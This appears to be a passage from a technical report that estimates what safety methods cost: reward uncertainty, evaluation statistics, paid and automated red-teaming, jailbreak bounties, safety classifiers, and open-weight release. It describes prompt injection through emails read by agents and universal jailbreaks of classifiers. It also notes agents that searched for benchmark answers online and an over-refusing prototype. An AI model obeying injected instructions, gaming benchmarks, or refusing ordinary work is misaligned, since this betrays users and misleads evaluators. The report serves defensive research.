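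Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a policy on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. They sent 21,363 pairs to the judge, 18.3% of all pairs. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general instruction following, rose from 28.1% to 29.8%. At one cent per label, those calls would cost about $210. The price could be much higher, because DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before each verdict. At 36 cents per label, the top of the range for AI labels, the calls would cost about $7,700.

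Comparing responses in pairs also becomes expensive as the number of responses per prompt grows. Four responses make six pairs, but 16 make 120. The main reinforcement-learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 16 responses per prompt, would produce about 7.4 million pairs. Sending 18.3% of them to a judge would take 1.3 million calls and cost about $13,500 at one cent per call. A developer could reduce this cost by comparing only some of the pairs.

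For a typical 8-billion-parameter model, the methods need roughly the following on top of standard training:

| Method | Extra labels for training | Extra computing | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | None | About one reward-model pass per response | About 5 GB |
| Information bottleneck with distance penalty | None | Almost none | Almost none |
| Reweighting fragile scores (Ono and colleagues) | None | Almost none | Almost none |
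| Pessimistic DPO with five adapters | None, but each adapter sees a fifth of the data | Repeated draws or five passes per answer, on every use | Less than 1 GB |
| Stronger judge for uncertain pairs | None from people | Judge calls, plus a reward-model pass for each ordering of each pair | None if the judge is rented |

### What it costs to choose λ

The developer still has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the total weight on GSM8K from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (the penalty alone). With 512 answers, accuracy rose from 71.2% at 0 to 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. Any share from 0.6 upwards worked fairly well. But the penalty alone was best on BigBench-Hard, so a share chosen for one task may not suit another.

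The predictor also needs tuning. Simpler predictors reproduced the reward model's features less accurately but selected better answers, so the design with the lowest training error isn't necessarily the best. The GSM8K problems came with correct answers, so all these tests were easy to run. Ono and colleagues likewise chose their settings using the larger reward model that stood in for human judgement.

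A developer working on medical advice has neither. In best-of-n, it can reuse the same answers and scores for every value of λ and pay only to judge the answers chosen, but reinforcement learning requires a separate run for each value. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and reward model, a run over 980,000 responses of 1,000 tokens would cost at least $200, so trying five values would cost at least $1,000 in computing. With 200 judgements for each value, labels would add $1,000 at ordinary rates or $8,000 (16% of the small team's budget) at expert rates.

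Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive λ instead of tuning it. They imagine an adversary who can lower the reward but is penalised for each nat by which the reward's distribution changes. If the penalty per nat equals β, the weight of RLHF's KL penalty, and the reward is normally distributed, the pessimistic score is the average reward minus its variance divided by 2β.

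The formula can penalise uncertainty far too heavily when the possible rewards don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the breezy answer has an 80% chance of a reward of 3 and a 20% chance of −1. The average is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β at 0.25, the formula gives −2.9, although the reward can't be below −1. The exact calculation gives −0.6.

The derivation also assumes that the uncertainty estimates are the right size, and checking that takes labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, set aside 20% of their labelled training data to adjust the estimates. A developer with 10,000 labels at $1 each would be holding back $2,000 worth from reward model training. The adjusted estimates were good at identifying reliable scores on three datasets, including one about safety. But Pan and colleagues didn't train a policy in these experiments,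 and they warn that the estimates may become unreliable as the policy's responses change.

### When no value of λ works

If the comparisons contain too few good answers, tuning can't help. Suppose the vague warfarin answer has a score of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the careful one a score of 2 and an uncertainty of 1.2, and the breezy one a score of 3 and an uncertainty of 1.5. The pessimistic scores are then:

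| λ | Vague | Careful | Breezy | Careful, after more comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 2.25 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −2.80 | −3.00 | 0.80 |

With the original uncertainty, the careful answer doesn't score highest at any λ. The dangerous answer wins when λ is small, and the vague answer wins when λ is large, even though the careful answer is a real improvement on it. The last column shows the careful answer's score after new comparisons have reduced its uncertainty to 0.3. The careful answer then wins at any λ from about 0.8 to 5, so the developer needs to tune λ much less.

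If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant comparisons, reducing it from 1.2 to 0.3 takes 16 times as many comparisons. A developer with 30 comparisons that include careful answers about drug interactions would need another 450. Having pharmacists judge these at $8 each would cost $3,600, about 7% of the small team's budget.

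## Holding data back to test the trained model

A developer who has trained a policy against an ensemble or a pessimistic reward still has to check whether the policy's answers have improved. The training score can't show this, because it also rises when the policy overoptimizes the reward. The developer needs data that wasn't used in training, and the main expense is collecting enough judgements for a useful test.

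### Splitting the comparisons

A developer with 10,000 comparisons could use them like this:

1. Divide the comparisons into three parts, keeping all comparisons for the same prompt together.
2. Train one reward model on 4,500 comparisons and use it to steer the policy's training.
3. Train another on a separate 4,500 and use it only for measuring.
4. Check both reward models on the remaining 1,000.
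5. Save copies of the policy during training and score their answers with the measuring model. If that score levels off while the steering model's score keeps rising, go back to an earlier copy.
6. Give the chosen policy and the starting model a set of prompts that nobody has used before, and pay people to compare the answers.

For step 4, *RewardUQ* describes two kinds of check, accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match the labellers' choices. Among responses the model gives a 73% chance of winning, for example, labellers should have picked about 73%. With 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to spot a broken reward model but too large to choose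 between two good ones.

Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for training the steering model. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, with p at 0.01, cutting the comparisons from 10,000 to 4,500 lowers the limit on the policy's gain by about 8%. Replacing the missing 5,500 would cost $5,500 with human labels or $55 with AI labels. Training the extra reward model costs about a dollar at 8 billion parameters. A small team could instead download a public reward model to measure the gain, provided it wasn't trained on the same comparisons.

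The measuring model can reveal mistakes unique to the steering model, but not biases that both models learned from the same labellers. Only the new judgements in step 6 can show whether people prefer the result.

### Why old labels and public benchmarks aren't enough

During training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers, so its accuracy on a fixed set of other responses can be misleading, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out.

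In the warfarin example, a reward model that misjudged only the pairs with exactly one breezy answer would be 98% accurate on pairs from the starting model but only 54% accurate on pairs from the most heavily optimized policy. The old labels are still correct, but very few of them concern the answer the policy now gives most often.

Public benchmarks for reward models have the same weakness. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three such benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following.

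*RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. In best-of-16 sampling, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests.

For reinforcement learning, the benchmark score mainly helped to rule out poor reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training with suitable reward models raised this to around 60, whether the reward model had scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different mixes of prompts. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Even a small team has the resources to do this.

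The benchmark is less useful for safety. Several leading reward models already score above 95% on its 450 safety prompts, so their scores barely distinguish them.

### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose people really prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's 52% of the time. The measured win rate will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.5/√n for n comparisons. To keep false alarms to 5%, the developer should accept only a result at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To detect the real improvement 80% of the time, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. The two-point gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

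0.02 = 2.8 × 0.5 / √n, so n = 70² = 4,900

Label noise shrinks the gap. If a random 25% of the labels are reversed, the expected win rate is 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 48% = 51%. Halving the gap means the test needs four times as many comparisons, or 19,600.

For rare failures, the number of outputs a developer needs to test is about three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. If a policy fails once in 10,000 outputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 30,000 outputs. A developer who finds no failures in 30,000 outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

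The table uses this report's working prices and assumes that judging one output costs as much as comparing two:

| What the test should show | Judgements | AI labels | Ordinary human labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 52% win rate differs from 50% | 4,900 | $49 | $4,900 | $39,200 |
| The same, with 25% of labels flipped | 19,600 | $196 | $19,600 | $156,800 |
| Failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $3,000 | $24,000 |
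| Failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $30,000 | $240,000 |

If labelling errors are random, cheaper labels are the better buy. Ordinary labellers who are wrong 25% of the time cost $19,600, half as much as experts who never make a mistake.

More labels don't remove a judge's bias. If an AI judge slightly favours long answers, a policy that has only become wordier could get a 52% win rate, and spending $49 on labels would measure the judge's bias precisely rather than any improvement in the policy.

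AI judges are more useful in the search for rare failures. A judge could read all 30,000 outputs for $300 and pass the suspicious ones to an expert. If it flagged 1% of them, the expert's checks would cost $2,400, for a total of $2,700, compared with $240,000 for an expert to read every output. If the judge missed a tenth of real failures, the test would need about 33,000 outputs to make up for them.

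The developer has to measure the judge's miss rate on known failures. A judge that catches 59 out of 59 has a miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the known failures resemble the ones the policy would produce, which is hard to ensure.

A good model can easily fail the strict version of this test. A model that fails once in 20,000 outputs is twice as safe as the test requires, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 outputs without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of outputs needed to about 47,000.

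### Which numbers a small developer can't reduce

These formulas don't depend on the size of the model or the developer's budget, so a small team needs the same 30,000 outputs as a large laboratory to rule out the same failure rate. At the ordinary human price, that would take 60% of the small team's budget, 1.5% of the open-weight project's and at most 0.03% of the laboratory's.

A small team can use fewer comparisons only by testing for a larger difference between models. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 comparisons, while detecting 60% takes about 190. With the smaller test, the team would miss most small improvements and declines.

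A service that answers 200 questions a day could also tolerate a higher failure rate. At one failure in 10,000 answers, it would have about seven failures a year, whereas a service that answers a million questions a day would have 100 a day. That is a reasonable argument for a looser standard when the harm is mild, but a much weaker one for medical advice, because a user who asks about warfarin faces the same risk from either service.

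Realistic prompts are also slow to collect, since the team's users would take 150 days to ask 30,000 questions. Drawing ten answers to each of 3,000 questions is faster, but answers to the same question tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than answers to 30,000 separate questions. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* needs far fewer samples, but it requires a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

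### How a test set wears out

Each time a developer uses test results to choose between models, the results become a little less trustworthy. Suppose ten new versions of a policy are as good as the old one, and the developer compares each with it on the same 4,900 prompts. The standard error is 0.7 points, so if the errors are independent, the luckiest version will appear to win about 51.1% of the time. With 100 versions, the luckiest will appear to win about 51.8% of the time, a gain of 1.8 points over an even split, which is almost as large as the improvement the test was meant to detect.

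The developer can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among ten tests raises the number of comparisons needed per test from 4,900 to about 8,300, and dividing it among 100 tests raises the number to about 11,700.

This correction doesn't help a developer who reads the bad answers and trains the next version to fix them. The test then partly measures how well the policy has learned those particular questions.

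A reasonable rule is to buy new judgements for every policy considered for release and to replace the prompts after about ten such decisions. The developer should replace the prompts immediately if anyone has trained on them or written training data in response to the failures. The measuring reward model or AI labels are good enough for everyday choices, such as picking a saved copy or a value of λ.

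A test is hardest to renew when it relies on expert judges. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models gradually becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the organization loses access to the experts who took part.

Public test sets also become less reliable as more developers use them. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. The new version is harder by design, but there is also some evidence that some developers had tuned their models to the old one. Scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the *RewardBench 2* team had trained itself.

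Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are often worse protected. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an analysis of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out set and another five held back the wrong kind of task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and Stroebl found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

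The false-alarm rate also rises, from 5% to about 19%, if a developer checks the results after each of ten equal batches of labels and stops at the first significant one. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that remains valid however often the developer checks, and that uses AI judgements to decide which items people should review. With this method, a small team could stop paying for labels as soon as the estimate was precise enough.

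### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. In its simplest form,

estimate = AI average on the large set + average of (human − AI) on the small set

Suppose an AI judge picks the new policy in 58% of 50,000 comparisons. In a separate 2,000 comparisons, the judge picks it 59% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by 5 points, so the corrected estimate for the 50,000 comparisons is 53%.

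The correction removes the judge's average bias, even if the judge is poor. A refined version gives the AI labels less weight when they are less informative. The share of human labels it saves is

saving = ρ² × N / (n + N)

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI verdicts, n is the number of human labels and N is the number of additional AI labels. With a correlation of 0.5 and a very large N, the developer saves 25%, and the 4,900 comparisons fall to about 3,700.

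Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the savings on two public collections of human comparisons between chatbots:

| Source of the AI labels | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| 2-billion-parameter reward model | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned on human comparisons | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
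| The same, fine-tuned on human comparisons | 24.8% | 12.6% |

They fine-tuned each reward model on comparisons between other chatbots, so the savings carried over to a chatbot it hadn't seen.

Saving 12.2% on a $4,900 test is worth about $600, but 50,000 AI labels at a cent each would use up $500 of that. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter reward model could score the same pairs for a few dollars and save up to 24.8%, or about $1,200. The method saves more when the human labels come from experts, because 24.8% of $39,200 is about $9,700.

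Much larger savings are unlikely for the best models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that corrections of this kind can save at most half the human labels if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at its task. In their main experiments, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

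This limit favours small developers. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. A small team can often rent a judge far stronger than its own model, but a large laboratory testing its best model may have no stronger judge available.

A high agreement rate between an AI judge and people doesn't guarantee any saving. If 99% of a policy's answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with people 99% of the time, but its labels contain no information about which answers are dangerous. Before buying AI labels in bulk, a developer should have both people and the judge label a small sample and calculate the correlation between their labels.

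Skipping the human labels altogether is much riskier. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026) compared machine translation systems using an AI judge. The judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

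The human sample can't be tiny, though. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's simulations with 20 human labels, the standard corrected test gave false alarms 7 to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly flipping signs in the data, kept the false alarm rate close to 5%.

### The rising price of testing agents

Judging the answers makes up most of the cost of testing an ordinary chatbot. With agents, producing the outputs can be expensive too, because a single task may take many calls to a model. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per attempt.

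Testing one agent on most of these benchmarks typically costs about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). The most expensive single run, on the GAIA benchmark, cost $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a similar range for recent models, from several hundred dollars for one pass over a common programming benchmark to more than $2,200 for a harder one. Developers may need dozens of such passes while building a model.

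One attempt per task also gives little evidence of reliability. Hugging Face cites an agent benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would raise Kapoor and Stroebl's bill to about $320,000. For a single agent at Ndzomga's typical price, eight runs would cost $6,400, or 13% of the small team's budget.

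Limiting how much compute the agent can use makes a test cheaper but may hide what the agent can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve.

Developers can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga keeps only those that earlier agents solved 30 to 70% of the time, which removes 44 to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserves the ranking of agents. The smaller set is less reliable for predicting an agent's score. It also doesn't suit a search for rare failures, because it leaves out the tasks that agents rarely fail.

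Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 attempts. At $1.84 each, they would cost about $55,000, more than the small team's entire budget, not counting the cost of judging the results. Using a smaller model does lower this cost. On one programming benchmark, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. At 8 cents each, 30,000 attempts would cost $2,400.

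## Paying people and programs to attack the model

A model may answer tens of thousands of ordinary questions safely and still give a dangerous answer to someone determined to get one. Developers look for such answers before release by paying people to attack the model or using programs to do it. Expert attackers cost well over $100 an hour, and they can take days to find the most serious failures.

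### What a red-team set contains

Each entry in a red-team set contains an attack, the model's responses and a grade. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published an early large set in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), with 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's models. A worker talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the model gave two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

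The choices between responses are comparisons, so Ganguli and colleagues could train a reward model directly on them. They used the reward model to pick the least harmful of 16 responses and to train a policy. A developer can also write a safe answer to each attack and use it as a demonstration, or train a classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful questions and responses.

A developer can use the set as a test by repeating the attacks on a new version of the model and counting the failures. A random split isn't enough to keep the test separate from training, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. About 50 of the workers produced 80% of the attacks in the 2022 set, and some just filled in a template with different words. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic project, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges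 from people whose attacks were not in the training data.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is difficult. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attacks from the 2022 set and judged whether it had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some attacks asked about weapons or drugs, and the crowdworkers may not have known enough chemistry to tell whether the answer was right.

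*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) graded such answers with rubrics. A model without safety training answered each forbidden question, and a language model turned those answers into a list of key facts. A grader model then counted how many of those facts appeared in the response an attacker obtained. The response counted as a success if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safety training. The highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited weaknesses in the rubric grading instead of getting past the safeguards.

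In the 2022 experiments, the models that picked the least harmful of 16 responses were the hardest to attack, but they tended to achieve this by being evasive. A red-team set therefore also needs harmless questions, so the developer can see how many the model refuses.

### What attackers charge

Four published efforts give an idea of the price:

| Effort | People | Hours | Payments | Price per hour |
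|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | Not reported | $7.50–9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | About $15–20 |
| Sharma and colleagues, bounty program | 183 active participants | About 4,720 | $95,000 | About $20 |
| Anthropic, public demonstration, 2025 | 339 participants | About 3,700 | $55,000 | About $15 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 7 experts | 144 | About $20,000 | About $139 |

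The last row comes from *Render Before Reading*, for which Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) hired experienced attackers through a specialist company to test for prompt injection. In this kind of attack, text that an AI agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions from an attacker. The hired attackers submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 of them worked on at least one model. The average cost was about $7 per attack, or $52 per successful attack.

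The hourly prices for the bounty program and the demonstration are averages over everyone who took part, including people who earned nothing. A bounty pays only for results, so participants bear most of the risk. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and participants' reports, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417, so the true price could be from $13 to $29 an hour.

A small team can't count on attracting attackers at the prices existing bounty programs pay. Anthropic had 800 applications for its program, and people may be less keen to attack a model they have never heard of. The prizes are also large. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 per report, and Cunningham and colleagues offered maximum payments of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. One $35,000 payment would take 70% of the small team's budget.

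None of these figures includes the cost of the staff who write the target questions, answer participants and check reports. Having an expert spend half an hour on each of the 113 reports that Sharma and colleagues received would add about $5,700, at the rate assumed here for expert time.

### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's two projects involved thousands of hours of attacks. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's question before it reached the model and another to check the response as the model wrote it. They then gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked them to find a universal failure, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all ten.

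Constitutional Classifiers estimates that people spent over 3,000 hours attacking its prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected model and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run it. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

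People did better than the automated attacks. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demonstration in which participants tried to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, after more than 300,000 conversations in total.

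Cunningham and colleagues then tested the older design further and developed three replacements. They counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Queries from attackers | High-risk failures | Computing, relative to older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
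| One classifier that reads question and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

The final system first runs a probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from numbers the protected model has already calculated while writing its response. A probe needs thousands of times less computing than even a small separate classifier. Only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags goes to a separate model, and the system then combines the two scores. The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

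The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single classifier in the second row. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%, although the versions in the two papers aren't identical.

For a large laboratory, that saving can matter more than the attackers' fees. A developer that spends $1 million on running its model would pay $237,000 for the 2025 classifiers, and the bill would grow with traffic. The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. Cunningham and colleagues paid bounties and don't report the total. Extrapolating from the $139 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid gives about $236,000 for 1,700 hours. That amount would be nearly five times the small team's budget, 12% of the open-weight project's and at most 0.24%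 of the large laboratory's.

Even that much testing leaves doubt about whether the final system is safer than the older one. If the final system failed as often as the older one, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The campaigns also differed in some of their questions and prizes.

### What a small budget would miss

The older design had one high-risk failure in about 53,000 queries. Attackers on the final system sent about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, finding one such failure in the older design would take about 470 hours and, at $139 an hour, cost roughly $65,000.

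Four of the 13 failures were universal, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average, or about $3,750 each. That average understates the cost of finding a universal failure because it leaves out everyone who looked and found nothing. Testers found one universal failure per roughly 174,000 queries.

The table shows the chance that a developer testing the older design would find at least one failure, if failures turn up at a constant rate:

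| Spending | Expert hours | Queries | Chance of finding a high-risk failure | Chance of finding a universal failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 72 | 8,200 | 14% | 5% |
| $20,000 | 144 | 16,400 | 26% | 9% |
| $50,000 | 360 | 41,000 | 54% | 21% |
| $236,000 | 1,700 | 194,000 | 97% | 67% |

A small team that spent its whole budget on attackers would still have a 79% chance of missing every universal failure, compared with 33% for a laboratory that spent $236,000.

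These odds could be too pessimistic, because they combine the price of hired experts with the results of a bounty open to people of varying skill. No bounty participant found a method that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-classifier system in the third row of the earlier table. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal attacks on it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

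A small team's model would also probably be much easier to attack than one behind Anthropic's classifiers. If one attack in 100 works, an expert sending 114 queries an hour would find a failure in the first hour on average, so it's well worth paying an expert for a few hours to find common failures. Such a small test reveals little about rare failures. Even if it finds none, the rule for zero observed failures can't give a reliable upper limit on the failure rate, because the expert's queries aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try.

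### Public attacks and automated attackers

The cheapest test is to reuse published attacks. The 2022 set is free to download, as are standard collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench. But old attacks make a new model look safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 published defences and found that human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

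A program can adapt its attacks to the model. One language model writes an attack, the target responds, a judge grades the response, and the attacker uses the grade to improve its next attempt. Free software for this testing includes Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Petri, from Anthropic. If the attacker and the judge each cost a cent per attempt, 100,000 attempts would cost $2,000, the price of about 14 expert hours. Running the target model would add to this cost, especially for agents that take many steps.

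Zhang and colleagues used fixed attacks, people and two kinds of automated attacker on the same benchmark for AI agents. These are the shares of tasks on which at least one attack worked, without the paper's own defence:

| Model | Seven fixed attacks | Human experts | People and programs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
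| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 47.6% | 83.3% |

The comparison is rough because the fixed attacks covered 130 tasks in four areas and the experts attempted only 42 banking tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had instructions to act without asking for clarification, which made it easier to attack. Still, a developer relying on the fixed attacks would have thought three of the four models were almost completely safe.

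Programs can also find failures that people miss. On GPT-5.4 mini, adding the programs' attacks raised the total from 47.6% to 83.3%. These attacks added nothing on the two strongest models, but the programs had been trained against other models, so this wasn't a fair test of what they could do.

Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that the successful attacks found by earlier adaptive attackers covered only a limited range of meanings. A thousand successful attacks may therefore expose only a few weaknesses, so a developer should count distinct kinds of failure.

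People also test parts of the system that a benchmark leaves out. In Anthropic's first bounty program, one participant seemed to have found a universal failure. The classifier had flagged the response, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through. Repeating stored attacks against only the classifier wouldn't have revealed the error. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that regular human attacks have to accompany synthetic tests.

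An open-weight project might get some human testing through a contest without paying for it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by the AI Security Institute and several leading laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest that covered 13 models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Its 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 conversations, or about one in 31. But the organisers choose the models, and they may not include one from a little-known project.

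### Guard models and data written from rules

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a ready-made classifier that a developer can download and run alongside its own model. For a service that gets 200 questions a day, an 8-billion-parameter guard model would need less than one GPU hour a year, or about $2.50, to check exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. It would fit on one H100 beside an 8-billion-parameter policy.

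Filters for prompt injection vary a great deal in how well they protect a model. Zhang and colleagues tested three published ones, using three attacks that an automated attacker had found. Without a filter, at least one attack worked on GPT-5.4 mini for 82.1% of tasks. One filter made no difference and another cut the figure to 64.3%. The best cut it to 32.1%, but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 98% to 88%. The attacks weren't tuned to beat any of these filters, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

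A developer with a specific worry can train its own classifier, as Sharma and colleagues did:

1. Write one list of topics to block and another of similar but harmless topics. For a health assistant, the first might include help with poisoning someone, and the second ordinary questions about drug interactions.
2. Have a model without safety training write questions and answers on every topic in both lists.
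3. Remove refusals and answers that are off the subject.
4. Translate and reword the examples to add variety.
5. Train the classifier on the result, together with ordinary harmless conversations.
6. Set the threshold for blocking by measuring how many harmless questions the classifier refuses.

At a cent per example, 100,000 examples would cost $1,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter classifier once on 1,000 tokens per example would cost about $10. Even the small team could afford this and could update the classifier later by adding a topic to the list.

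Without the examples based on the list of harmless topics, the classifier's robustness fell by over 40% in one of Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Even with those examples, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. A pharmacist using the health assistant might therefore get many more refusals than other users.

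A team that releases its weights can't make others run the classifier.

### Training the model on a few hundred examples

The alternative is to train the model to behave safely, and the first improvements take little data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added a few hundred safety demonstrations to the ordinary instructions they used to train Llama models. The demonstrations were about 3% of the data and made the models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

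An AI model could write 500 demonstrations for about $5, at a cent each. If a pharmacist spent 15 minutes writing each one, the set would cost $12,500, a quarter of the small team's budget. A sensible compromise is to have the AI write them all and pay the pharmacist to spend five minutes checking each one, which would cost about $4,200.

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse plainly dangerous requests, but they can't cover everything an attacker might try. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that the benefits of training a model on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as code when the training attacks were in ordinary text.

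Training against an attacker that keeps adapting works better but takes more compute. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow its developer's instructions when a user or a document contradicts them. An attacker model wrote new attacks against the current version throughout training, and short programs graded the responses, so the process needed no human labels. OpenAI has published the tasks and grading programs, so a small team can use them with its own attacker model.

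The trained model resisted 88.2% of attacks from people who adapted their attacks to it, up from 63.8%. It scored 99% or higher on several fixed tests, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed most of the remaining weakness. Training also slightly lowered the model's quality in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

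## What releasing the weights changes

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all the behaviour trained into its parameters, or weights, but not the classifiers, monitoring and later fixes that stay on the developer's servers. The same safety budget therefore buys less protection for an open-weight project than for a laboratory that hosts its own model, although the loss is much larger for some safeguards than for others.

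### What travels with the download

| Safeguard | What the download includes | What stays with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Training against an ensemble or a pessimistic score | The resulting behaviour | The reward models, unless the developer publishes them |
| Best-of-n on every use | Nothing | The whole safeguard |
| Held-out and red-team tests | Fixes made before release | Fixes made after release |
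| Classifiers | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them separately | The power to make users go through them |
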